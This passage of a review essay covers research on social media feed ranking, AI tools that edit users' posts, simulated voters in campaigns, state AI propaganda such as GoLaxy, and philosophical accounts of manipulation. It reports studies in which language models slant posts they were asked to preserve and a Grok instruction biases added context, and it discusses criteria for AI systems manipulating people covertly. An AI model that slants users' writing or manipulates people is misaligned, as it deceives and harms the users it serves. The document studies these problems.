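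The researchers recruited 806 American users, collected the first ten posts from each version of their feed, and had each person rate their posts in random order. Posts from the ranked feed expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24. Readers also reported feeling angrier, by 0.27 standard deviations, and thinking worse of the other side, by 0.17. The ranked feed made them slightly happier, but also sadder and more anxious. The researchers had expected it to leave people happier and less angry, since platforms want users to return.

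Users rated the ranked posts slightly higher overall than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political posts they preferred the chronological selection by 0.18. Predicted reactions are therefore a poor guide to which political posts people want to see. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues studied the feeds of 715 American users and traced a similar mismatch to tensions in what people engage with (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions in engagement*, 2026).

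Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the roughly twenty posts by what each user said they wanted to see. This reduced anger and hostility, but almost entirely by removing posts from the other side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the user's opponents were about as common as before. Because the re-ranking had so few posts to choose from, the test can't show what would happen if a platform offered civil posts from opponents instead.

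The study measured feelings immediately after each post, so it doesn't show that the ranked feed changed anyone's views for long. The participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) altered what people saw over several days to test whether a feed changes attitudes. A browser extension re-ordered the X feeds of 1,256 consenting Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence, and flagged posts with at least four of them. After three days without changes, the extension either moved flagged posts far down people's feeds or added more of them, for one week. Control groups kept their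 usual feeds.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party | +2.1 points | −2.5 points |
| Anger while using the feed | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |
| Sadness while using the feed | −3.7 points | +4.4 points |

The researchers measured every feeling on a scale from 0 to 100, and they compare the changes in warmth to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. This comparison makes the changes sound more certain than they are, since the plausible range for the first change runs from 0.15 to 4.06 points. The changes in warmth were still detectable in a survey after the experiment, but the changes in anger and sadness were not. About three quarters of participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, so a platform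 could shift people's feelings this way without most of them realising.

Showing people more or fewer hostile posts made no statistically significant difference to how long they spent on X or how often they liked and shared posts. Piccardi and colleagues suggest that platforms could therefore reduce hostility without losing much engagement. But the rate of likes rose from 4.5% to 5.5% with more hostile posts and fell from 5.0% to 4.2% with fewer. In a study of this size, these differences could be due to chance, but if they are real, a company with hundreds of millions of users would care about them.

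### The Meta null results and the dispute over them

The largest earlier experiments found no such changes in attitudes. During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced some users' ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes or polarisation over periods of up to three months. Another experiment in the project, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), greatly reduced how much people saw from politically similar sources. This also reduced their exposure to uncivil posts and to sources that often spread misinformation, but the researchers did not find that like-minded sources polarised people.

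Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer an explanation for these null results. In the summer of 2023, without X's involvement, they randomly assigned American X users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off.

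| Outcome, in standard deviations | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Following conservative accounts | +0.17 | +0.01 (not significant) |

People whom the researchers switched from a chronological feed to an algorithmically ranked one became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. These changes seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists, and 58% fewer from news organisations.

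Switching the algorithm off did not reverse these views, probably because people kept following the accounts they had added while it was on. Those who tried the ranked feed began following more conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. After seven weeks, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. A user who leaves the ranked feed therefore doesn't return to the feed they would have had without it. This can't happen in the basic theory of performative prediction, which assumes that the population depends only on the model currently in use.

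A weakness of this explanation is that the roughly 1,200 people in the switching-on comparison had all chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. They may differ from other users in ways that made them react more strongly. Gauthier and colleagues got the same results after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not adjust for personality.

Milli and colleagues note that ranking changes what people write, as well as which posts they see. Critics also say the Meta experiments could not measure this effect on writing. If a few users switch to a chronological feed while everyone else stays on the ranked one, those few still read posts by people who have learned what the algorithm ranks highly. The null result for a few users therefore doesn't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed.

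Researchers usually need a platform's cooperation to run such experiments, but CSMaP's *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025) notes that they rarely get it. Gauthier and colleagues add that a company can change its algorithm during a study without telling the researchers. Their own experiment was also exposed to this risk. Because they worked independently, they had a smaller sample and relied mostly on self-reports of whether people had stayed on their assigned feed.

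The X experiment also partly supports the Meta results, since it found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between parties. Piccardi and colleagues did find an effect on hostility, but their intervention targeted hostile posts directly, whereas switching to a chronological feed does not. The Meta studies are good evidence that switching off ranking for some users for a few months does little to reduce polarisation, but weak evidence that years of ranking have had no effect.

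Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), sees the shift as a by-product of promoting whatever holds attention, which in this case happened to be conservative content. None of this evidence shows that X intended to make its users more conservative. On other platforms, the shift could go in a different direction. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) found uneven partisan exposure in more than 280,000 recommendations, but the study used fake accounts, so its results don't show whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

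### AI tools that edit what people write

Feed ranking chooses among posts people have written, but AI writing tools can change the posts themselves. To test this, researchers at Oxford and the Hasso Plattner Institute gave nine language models human-written arguments and posts on 13 disputed topics (*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026). They asked the models to draft or improve social media posts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years.

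Software then scored each text from 0, fully against the position, to 1, fully in favour. In all but a few combinations of model and topic, the models consistently shifted posts in one direction. They tended to favour gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and to push against atheism and the death penalty, according to *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, a summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026). Asking a model for its opinion would not reliably reveal these shifts. For example, the models spoke positively about atheism but made posts about it less favourable. This part of the study measured text, and no person read the edited posts or decided whether to accept them.

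To estimate what such edits could do to public opinion, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted a standard model of how people influence one another. In each round, everyone updates their opinion as follows:

new opinion = *λ* × starting opinion + (1 − *λ*) × average opinion in others' posts, after AI editing.

The weight *λ* measures how firmly people hold to their starting view. Suppose it is 0.2 for everyone, all opinions start at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and the AI tool shifts every post up by 1 point. In the first round people read posts at 51, so their opinions move to 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 51 = 50.8. They then write posts at 50.8, which the tool raises to 51.8, and opinions move to 51.44. Repeating the 1-point edit every round eventually moves the average opinion up 4 points to 54, where it settles because people read posts at 55 and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 55 = 54.

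In this simplified case, the final shift is (1 − *λ*)/*λ* times the size of the edit. If people give equal weight to their own starting view and to others' posts (*λ* = 0.5), the shift is 1 point. If *λ* is 0.8, it is a quarter of a point. If only 60% of people use the tool, and they are no more influential than the rest, the 4-point shift falls to 2.4 points.

A real tool may pull posts towards a particular position instead of always adding the same amount. Tsirtsis and colleagues derive a formula for this case, in which the AI acts like an extra neighbour whose opinion never changes. If the tool moves every post a tenth of the way towards 60, it again adds 1 point at the start. But the edits shrink as opinions approach 60, so the average settles only about 2.9 points higher.

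The researchers also ran simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, with edits modelled on those of Google's Gemma 3. When 60% of the simulated users had the AI edit their posts, the long-run shift in opinion on abortion was up to 8.9 times the average one-off change, depending on the simulation's settings. The shift was larger when simulated users were less attached to their starting views. The opinions and the influence between users were simulated, and the researchers assumed that people who use the tool accept every edit and that nothing else, such as the news, affects users. Earlier experiments with people support the underlying model of social influence, but nobody has yet measured this amplification on a live platform.

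If the amplification does occur, a campaign that trained a response predictor on the edited posts could also mistake the AI's changes for the public's own opinions and choose its next messages accordingly.

A platform can also create a bias through its instructions to a model. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated X's "Explain this post" feature, which uses the company's AI model, Grok, to add context to posts. They ran it on 39 posts supporting abortion rights and 39 opposing them. Grok's statements backed the post's position 35% of the time for posts supporting abortion rights, and more than half the time for posts opposing them. When the researchers removed an instruction to challenge mainstream narratives, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The test covered a single topic and posts from 2016, and another AI model judged Grok's statements, but it shows how one instruction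 could influence the context that many readers see.

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* that AI suggestions can also help people with different views keep talking. They had 711 people discuss political topics in small online groups, which participants could leave and join freely. When the AI suggested messages based only on the writer's own position, people remained about as divided by opinion as before. When its suggestions also took account of the other members' views, conversations became more positive and the groups more mixed, even though many participants used few or none of the suggestions. Telling people to write this way themselves had no detectable effect on how mixed the groups were. The discussions lasted twelve minutes in total, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would keep talking to those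 they disagree with once the suggestions stopped.

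## Who uses these models, and for what

Researchers ran most of the experiments described so far and published their methods. Campaigns, companies and governments publish much less about their own response predictors, and much of what they do publish is advertising. News reports also tend to conflate separate claims. A company may have built a predictor without selling it, a client may have bought it without using it to choose what people see, and a message chosen that way may not have changed anyone's mind. There is plenty of public evidence that companies build and sell these predictors, much less that clients use them to choose what people see, and almost none that the chosen messages have an effect.

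### Simulated voters in the 2026 midterms

By April 2026, Republican strategists were using simulated voters to prepare for that year's congressional elections, according to Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). One of their tools, Aaru, creates AI agents that match the voters of a given area and polls them about a candidate or an issue. It can also predict how voters would respond to an advertisement. Another tool, MiroFish, uses polls and news stories to forecast how an event such as the end of the Iran war would affect voters. Democrats were slower to adopt AI, partly because of worries about privacy and jobs. Axios quotes Republicans praising these tools, but it names no campaign that used them to choose an advertisement and reports no measured effect on voters.

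Three teenagers founded Aaru in 2024. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, reports that the company builds its agents from data such as card purchases, food-delivery orders and demographic records, and that its clients include McDonald's, Bayer and the accounting firm EY. Aaru says it trains on what people do rather than what they tell surveys. Ned Koh, one of the founders, cites an EY survey in which 82% of respondents said they would keep their parents' wealth manager after their parents died. Koh puts the share who actually do so at 20% to 30%. Aaru ran its simulation without seeing the survey results, and about 40% of its simulated respondents said they would keep the manager.

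If these figures are right, a simulation can sometimes predict behaviour better than a survey. But all the figures come from Koh, who did not disclose how the system works. Aaru's election record is also hard to assess. The Express Tribune reports that in 2024 the company predicted a New York congressional primary almost exactly, and that one campaign in California relied mainly on Aaru for its polling. Roytburg reports a similar success in New York City's mayoral primary and puts the number of voters at nearly 2 million. The rival vendor neuroflash points out that the June 2025 primary drew about 1.03 million votes, so the claim may refer to a different election. A forecast is convincing evidence only if an outsider held a copy before the votes were counted, and even a perfect forecast would not show that Aaru can rank advertisements.

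Simile sells digital twins. Its founder, Joon Sung Park, also led the Stanford work that simulated more than 1,000 real people from interviews. SiliconANGLE's *AI digital twin startup Simile raises $100M in funding* (2026) reports that the company raised $100 million in February 2026, and Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* reports a further $200 million later that year. Another investor's page, Bain Capital Ventures' *The Human Layer of AI*, describes work for CVS Health, an American pharmacy company, based on 2.9 million responses that more than 400,000 people agreed to provide. If those people understood what they were agreeing to, this is much better practice than building agents from purchase records. These pages describe business customers rather than political ones, and investors have an interest in praising the product.

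*Marginal Moments*, by the polling company Ipsos, is a rare published example of simulated voters reacting to real campaign material. AI personas read candidates' statements and news summaries during the 2024 British election. After reading the local candidates' statements, four out of five personas preferred a candidate from a party they had not previously favoured. Real voters are much harder to persuade, as the Swayable experiments showed. Ipsos says the personas are most useful for early creative work.

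Campaigns may be doing more than they admit. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Changing How Politics Is Practiced in America* (2025) predicts that the most important uses of AI in the 2026 midterms may not become known until 2027 or later. Strategists from both parties expect such tools to spread. In Pazzanese's *You like Ike* (2026), the Republican consultant Sara Fagen predicts that a campaign will eventually be able to send a different campaign to each of 20 million people, though probably not in 2028.

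Simulated voters could also affect politics even if no one uses them to choose a message. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies campaign technology at Syracuse University, told Karpas of a concern that politicians will ask AI what the public thinks and then repeat the answer to the public as fact. If voters are influenced by what politicians say is popular, they could adopt opinions that the simulation wrongly attributed to them.

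### Novelli's conditions for parties

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) sets out when a political party may use simulated focus groups. Its first condition is about purpose: a party that wants to learn how voters form and defend their views in conversation must always use real people, because language models tend to agree too readily, slip out of their assigned roles and lose minority opinions. A party that wants to compare messages may use simulation, but the more harm an error could do, the more the party must involve real people.

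| Cost of an error | Example | What the party needs |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Internal brainstorming | Invented voters, or voters modelled on real data |
| Limited and reversible | Scheduling, drafting answers to common questions | Voters modelled on real data, with human correction where possible |
| High | Paid advertising, targeting | Simulation corrected with real people's answers, then live testing before release |

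In one worked example, a party uses simulated swing voters to compare three messages, and message A does best. The party then holds three live focus groups, in which message B gets the strongest emotional response and people object to A for reasons the simulation missed. The party chooses B, uses simulation again to prepare for attacks on it, and tests the revised version on a final live group.

Focus groups are too small to be a good way to choose an advertisement by its effect. They usually have six to ten members, so three sessions would involve 18 to 30 people, while the Swayable experiments used hundreds for each advertisement. A focus group can show that people find a message insulting or don't believe it, but not which of two decent messages wins more votes. Novelli and colleagues also accept experiments as live testing, and a party choosing between finished advertisements should run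 an experiment.

The conditions mainly protect a party from misreading voters. Requiring more realistic simulations may even leave voters worse off, since realism often depends on more personal data, including political opinions. Novelli and colleagues recognise this and ask parties to get explicit consent where the law requires it and to collect as little data as possible. However accurate the simulation is, they also rule out modelling another party's voters to design attacks, tuning messages to discourage particular groups from voting, and refining disinformation.

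The bans on disinformation and on discouraging voters are clear enough to write into a vendor's contract. The ban on designing attacks is harder to apply, because a campaign can describe almost the same work as an effort to win over undecided voters. Novelli and colleagues admit that none of the bans is self-enforcing. They recommend that parties record how they built each simulation, have different teams commission and interpret it, and bring in outside auditors for high-stakes uses. Separate teams would make it harder for a faction to keep ordering simulations until one supports what it already wanted to do.

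### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, became notorious for claiming that it could target voters by personality. It worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, among others. In 2014 Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at Cambridge University, had offered Facebook users a personality quiz through an app. About 270,000 people installed it. Facebook's rules at the time also let the app collect data about their friends, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

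The quiz scored people on five traits, such as openness to experience and neuroticism. Kogan's team used the answers to train a model that predicted these scores from the Facebook pages people had liked. The team then applied the model to the quiz-takers' friends and matched the predictions to American voter records. In theory, a campaign could then send a frightening advertisement about crime to anxious voters and a different one to everyone else.

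After a long investigation, Elizabeth Denham, then the UK Information Commissioner, reported to Parliament in October 2020 that the company had mostly used common methods and widely available technology. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the company's marketing and its work. The company had advertised that it held more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, which Denham thought might be an exaggeration.

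Even with good personality predictions, the company would still have needed to know which message works best on each personality. The public record contains no experiment showing that its personality targeting changed votes. The targeting may still have had some effect, since even weak predictions can help a sender sort a large population. The misuse of personal data was serious whether or not the predictions worked. The case is a reason to be sceptical of a company's claims about the influence it sells, including when its critics repeat them.

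### GoLaxy and state propaganda

The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* recounts that in April 2025 Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official now at Vanderbilt University, received a link to a cache of Chinese documents. They came from GoLaxy, a Beijing company that grew out of the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. Goldstein and a colleague, Brett Benson, released the archive through Vanderbilt as *The GoLaxy Documents*. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that a disgruntled employee appears to have leaked the files, and that most of the dated ones are from 2020, 2022 and 2023.

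The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026) summarises an analysis by Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, of documents describing a "Smart Propaganda System", or GoPro. GoPro is supposed to follow political news, identify people worth targeting, write content for particular audiences, and spread it through hundreds of fake accounts. GoLaxy held about 23 million Taiwanese household registration records, roughly one for every person on the island. In Hong Kong, it claimed to have identified about 3,000 key figures among 180,000 Twitter users.

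Goldstein and Benson write in *The era of A.I. propaganda has arrived, and America must act* (2025), an essay reprinted in The Salt Lake Tribune, that the system fits its content to a person's values, beliefs, emotional tendencies and vulnerabilities. A system can do this without predicting a message's effect. For example, it can write for an anxious nationalist without being able to tell which of two drafts would persuade that person. The files also contain a plan to simulate the preferences, thinking and language of target audiences and to create at least 100 virtual personas. This comes closest to a response predictor, but it is only a plan, and The Online Citizen reports no test of its accuracy.

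The documents also don't show that GoLaxy's campaigns worked. They contain no examples of the tailored conversations, and The New York Times could not determine whether GoPro had ever generated and distributed targeted propaganda automatically. During the pandemic, the company used fake Facebook accounts to promote Elon Musk's praise of China's Covid policies, but public opposition eventually forced the government to abandon its "Zero Covid" policy. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages to exploit divisions among voters. The party Beijing opposed kept the presidency, though in a weaker position, and experts disagree about whether the campaign had any effect. The company also collected profiles of 117 current and former members of the US Congress, but American officials saw no sign that it ran a campaign in the United States.

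*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) finds that fully autonomous propaganda systems still seem to be mostly in testing and that human operators run most campaigns with the help of software. Goldstein and Benson describe AI propaganda as already operational and sophisticated, but Ohlberg's account fits the evidence better, since Doublethink Lab could confidently link only four social media accounts to the Chinese company GoLaxy. GoLaxy was short of money and had trouble creating convincing fake people on Facebook. However, it is one of many firms in a large industry whose customers include police, courts, hospitals and universities. Most of the industry's work targets people in China, where the government can also censor any reply.

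GoLaxy denied building a bot network or psychological profiling tools, or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections. It said it was an independent business, that its products relied mainly on openly available data, and that it did not specially collect data on American officials. After The New York Times contacted GoLaxy, the company removed from its website references to its national security work for the Chinese government. The deletions make the denial less credible, but they aren't evidence that the technology works.

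Later reports confirm that influence operations use AI, but not that they choose messages by predicted effect. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes banning two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. Such bans can't stop a state from scoring propaganda with a downloaded model. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), a paper on designing simulated respondents, lists testing manipulative messages at scale as a possible misuse.

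A research centre linked to NATO ran a simulated exercise that used social media posts about farmers' protests in Europe to divide users into groups and write messages for each. In *AI in Precision Persuasion*, Haiduchyk, Shevtsov and Bergmanis-Korāts (2024) concluded that even limited data could support powerful tailored messages. Because the exercise was simulated, they were judging the messages rather than measuring their effect on people.

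### Testing messages in the public interest

Health agencies also want to know which messages work, and they have produced some of the best evidence. *A 680,000-person megastudy of nudges to encourage vaccination in pharmacies* (2022) reports an experiment in which Milkman and colleagues randomly assigned 689,693 Walmart pharmacy patients in autumn 2020 to receive one of 22 text reminders about flu vaccination, or none. Over three months, the reminders raised the vaccination rate by an average of 2.0 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.8%. At that rate, texting all 690,000 patients would add about 13,800 vaccinations. The most effective reminder told patients twice, three days apart, that a flu shot was waiting for them.

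The researchers compared the messages in a trial on patients, without using an AI response predictor. Neither experts nor members of the public had predicted which reminder would do best. A model would be useful if it could make that prediction, or at least pick 22 promising reminders from several hundred drafts before the trial. But in such large comparisons GPT-4's forecasts were only about as good as the pooled forecasts of experts, so a health agency would still need the trial. The reminder study measured vaccinations rather than clicks or stated intentions, which makes it far more informative than most tests of political advertisements.

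Simulation is more tempting in an emergency, because an agency can't spend months testing evacuation warnings on people during a flood. It could test its standard warnings on people in advance and use a model only for last-minute changes. It would have to be especially careful with groups that models misjudge, since a warning that works for most residents could still fail the people in the most danger.

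Even when a simulation has a good purpose, there is still the question of who should have a say in it. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (2026) argues that governments should not simulate populations without their participation, treat simulations of marginalised groups as neutral, or use simulations without accountability. A health agency preparing a vaccine reminder could meet the first condition by asking some of the intended recipients to help write and review the drafts.

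### How the users differ

A campaign, a propaganda agency and a hospital can all use the same predictor. These uses differ in how much the recipients, and anyone who disagrees with the sender, can find out about the messages and do about them.

| | Election campaigns | Covert state operations | Health agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the audience know? | Usually who is speaking, rarely how they chose the message | Neither | Usually who is speaking, rarely how they chose the message |
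| Is the aim public? | Yes, to win votes | No | Yes, such as more vaccinations |
| Can rivals answer? | Yes, if they see the message | Only after someone exposes the operation | Yes, critics can object publicly |
| Does anyone measure the effect? | Often, but usually in private | Little reliable public evidence | Sometimes, with published results |

The clearest difference between a campaign and a covert operation is that a campaign openly identifies itself as the sender. Voters who see a candidate's advertisement know to expect a one-sided argument, which they wouldn't know to expect from someone posing as a neighbour. But campaigns and health agencies rarely tell people that they chose a message based on its predicted effect, or which messages they rejected.

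Personal targeting could remove much of the remaining difference. An opponent can answer an advertisement broadcast across Ohio, but cannot answer one of Fagen's 20 million campaigns if only its recipient sees it. Journalists and fact-checkers would face the same problem. A public archive of every version would help only if someone had the time and tools to search it.

Measuring a message's effects doesn't always protect its audience. A campaign that tests its messages privately learns how to persuade people better, while voters and rivals learn nothing. The flu study is more useful to the public because anyone can see which reminders the researchers tried and how many people each one helped.

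## When steering people is acceptable: manipulation and consent

Campaigns, covert state operations and health agencies all choose messages for their effect, but few people would object equally to all three. Those who object often call the influence manipulation. Philosophers distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives people reasons they can weigh, and from coercion, which leaves them no acceptable alternative. They disagree about how to define manipulation, and whether a message chosen with a response predictor counts as manipulative depends on which of the main definitions is used.

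### Three accounts of manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as intentional, hidden influence on someone's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they make them. The influence is hidden if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Nearly everyone shares some weaknesses, such as the tendency to follow a crowd, but data about someone's life can also expose personal ones. A bank could, for example, aim advertisements for high-interest loans at people who are desperate for money. Susser and colleagues think hidden influence is especially harmful because people can usually allow for the influences they know about.

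Guilt trips show that manipulation doesn't have to be hidden. In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk describes a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York and keeps telling her how frightened her parents will be. The daughter may understand exactly what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip. Klenk also describes a marketing expert who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, yet she begins to wonder whether she should have children after all.

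Susser and colleagues suspect that in most open guilt trips, the manipulator has tried to hide the strategy and failed. This reply doesn't account for the baby advertisements, which keep working after the expert has recognised them. Klenk also objects that the definition makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is. If a car buyer sees through a salesman's flattery, then by this definition the salesman hasn't manipulated anyone, even though he would have treated a less attentive buyer the same way. A government that reasoned this way might teach the public to spot tricks without restricting the people who use them.

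Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation by the manipulator's intention. In his account, people ideally believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want most what they think they have most reason to do, and feel emotions that suit the situation. A manipulator tries to move someone away from these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. A neighbour who shouts a tornado warning isn't manipulating anyone, because fear is appropriate when a tornado is approaching. But suppose someone reminds an anxious partner of possible layoffs at work to win an argument about where to spend the holidays. Noggle counts the reminder as manipulation because the anxiety, even if reasonable, has nothing to do with the holidays.

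This account doesn't count honest appeals to emotion as manipulation, even ugly ones. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear isn't a manipulator by this definition, because the racist thinks the fear is appropriate. Noggle accepts this result and adds that the sincere racist may be behaving worse than a manipulator who only pretends to hold such views. Klenk offers another counterexample in *Interpersonal Manipulation*: a politician who wins votes with good arguments for protecting the environment but doesn't care about it. The voters end up with reasonable beliefs, so they haven't been led astray. Many people would call this politician insincere rather than manipulative, so the example is less convincing than that of the racist.

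Nagging and peer pressure are harder for Noggle to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that they don't seem to require a false belief or an inappropriate emotion. A teenager who gives in to friends and smokes may judge the situation accurately. In a 2025 book, Noggle therefore widened the definition to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including acting against one's better judgement.

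Klenk argues that someone acts manipulatively when they try to get another person to do, think or feel something without caring whether their method shows that person any reason for it. Klenk first called this carelessness but switched to "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because manipulators often plan carefully. A school cafeteria manager who puts salad at eye level may care a lot about the pupils' health. But the placement is still manipulative in Klenk's sense if the manager chose it because it sells salad, and not because it helps pupils see why they should eat it.

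This definition is too broad. A job applicant who wears a smart suit to an interview wants to make a good impression, and probably doesn't care whether the suit is any guide to how well they would do the job. The Stanford Encyclopedia uses a similar example against the idea that all non-rational influence is manipulation, and it is as much a problem for Klenk's definition. Klenk can reply that manipulation is often permissible, as when parents steer small children. But that doesn't settle which cases are wrong, which is the main question for someone judging a political advertisement.

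### A true advertisement chosen for fear

Suppose the Ohio campaign's opponent voted to cut funding for rural hospitals, and two of those hospitals then closed. All twelve of the campaign's scripts report this accurately and name the campaign as the sponsor. The staff use a response predictor to rate how much each script would frighten viewers, from 0 to 100, and run the one with the highest score. That script scores 71 and shows a father driving an unconscious child past a dark emergency room.

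Viewers can see the sponsor, the aim and the appeal to fear. They don't know that the campaign rejected eleven calmer scripts, and they couldn't easily find out, but they don't need to know this to notice that the advertisement is frightening and allow for it. On Susser and colleagues' account, it is therefore probably not manipulative. The answer changes if the campaign sends the advertisement only to parents whom a model has identified as anxious, without telling them, because it would then be exploiting a personal weakness and hiding that it was doing so.

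On Noggle's original account, whether this is manipulation depends on how much fear the staff think the facts justify. If they think about 70 is right, they are trying to make voters as worried as they should be. If they think 40 is right and have a script that scores 42, choosing the one that scores 71 is an attempt to frighten voters too much. A rule of choosing the highest-scoring script is itself a warning sign, because it sets no upper limit on fear. A campaign that wanted voters to feel appropriate fear would set a level and choose the script closest to it. If the staff applied the highest-score rule to a thousand scripts, they would probably end up with one that scores well above 71.

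Outsiders would have trouble proving any of this, because they would need to know what the staff believed. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, adds that dozens of people may work on a single advertisement, and it isn't clear whose beliefs count. A response predictor makes the problem worse. One person orders the scores, another runs the top-scoring advertisement, and possibly nobody in the campaign ever forms a view about how frightened voters should be. If nobody intends to lead voters astray, Noggle's original account does not count the advertisement as manipulation.

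Klenk's definition covers this case. If the staff would have run the top-scoring script whether or not it gave voters a reason to support their candidate, they were indifferent in Klenk's sense. The closed hospitals may be an excellent reason to support the candidate, but that isn't why the staff chose the script.

| What the campaign did | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Leading people astray (Noggle, 1996) | Indifference to reasons (Klenk) |
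|---|---|---|---|
| Scored only scripts that gave voters a good reason, and thought the fear was justified | No | No | Probably not |
| Ran the top score without considering whether the fear was justified | No | No | Yes |
| Ran the top score while privately thinking the fear excessive | No | Yes | Probably |
| Secretly sent it only to people a model had identified as anxious | Yes | Depends on how much fear the staff thought justified | Probably |

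The political theorist Keith Dowding proposes a stricter test, which Noggle discusses in the 2021 article. An appeal to emotion is not manipulative if the speaker really feels the emotion, and for the reasons given to the audience. A politician who fears immigrants as future voters for the other party, but presents them to the public as criminals, fails the test. So does a campaign manager who isn't worried about the hospital closures. Critics often cite Lyndon Johnson's 1964 "Daisy" advertisement, in which a small child counts just before a nuclear explosion, as a classic case of manipulation, even though its purpose was obvious. It passes Dowding's test if Johnson's team honestly feared that his opponent, Barry Goldwater, would start a nuclear war.

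Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, approach the subject from a different direction, because they are concerned with AI systems that manipulate people without their designers wanting it. They offer four criteria instead of one definition:

- Incentive: influencing people in a certain way would raise the system's score in training.
- Intent: the system reasons or plans about how its behaviour serves its objective. Carroll and colleagues mean nothing more than this by the word, and they still hold designers responsible.
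- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been without the influence.

The hospital advertisement clearly involves an incentive to frighten viewers, because the script is chosen only for the fear the model predicts. A model that scores finished scripts doesn't plan anything, so any intent belongs to the campaign. A chatbot that learned to build up to a frightening claim over several replies would come closer to having intent of its own. The influence is partly covert, because viewers can tell that the advertisement is frightening but not that its script was chosen for that reason. Whether it harms them depends on what they would have felt and done without it. It might make a viewer lose sleep for a week, or lead them to find out where the nearest open emergency room is.

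The criteria can't establish whether the advertisement is manipulative, and Carroll and colleagues say there is no agreed definition of manipulation that would settle the question. The criteria are useful in practice because an auditor can find out that a campaign ranked its scripts by fear without learning what the staff believed, and the campaign can remove the incentive by changing the score.

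### The defence that all politics selects for effect

The campaign could reply that politicians have always chosen their words for effect. Candidates repeat the lines that draw applause and drop those that don't. Burtell and Woodside (2023) note in *Artificial Influence* that democratic elections depend on persuasion, and that people know and accept that candidates will attempt it. Appeals to fear can be acceptable too. Governments use fear to discourage smoking and texting while driving, and Churchill's wartime speeches deliberately stirred emotion. Noggle finds it implausible to call any of these manipulative.

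This is a good answer to anyone who thinks selecting messages for their effect is wrong in itself. It is a weaker defence of response predictors, because Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found that selecting messages by instinct barely beats chance. Voters who tolerate that practice are tolerating something close to a random choice, so their tolerance doesn't show that they would accept a method that works.

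Traditional selection also involved someone who had to say the line, or at least read and approve it. A candidate may refuse to deliver a speech that seems shameful. A campaign that has a model write and score a thousand scripts reads only the few that the model predicts will cause the most fear, so people have far fewer chances to object.

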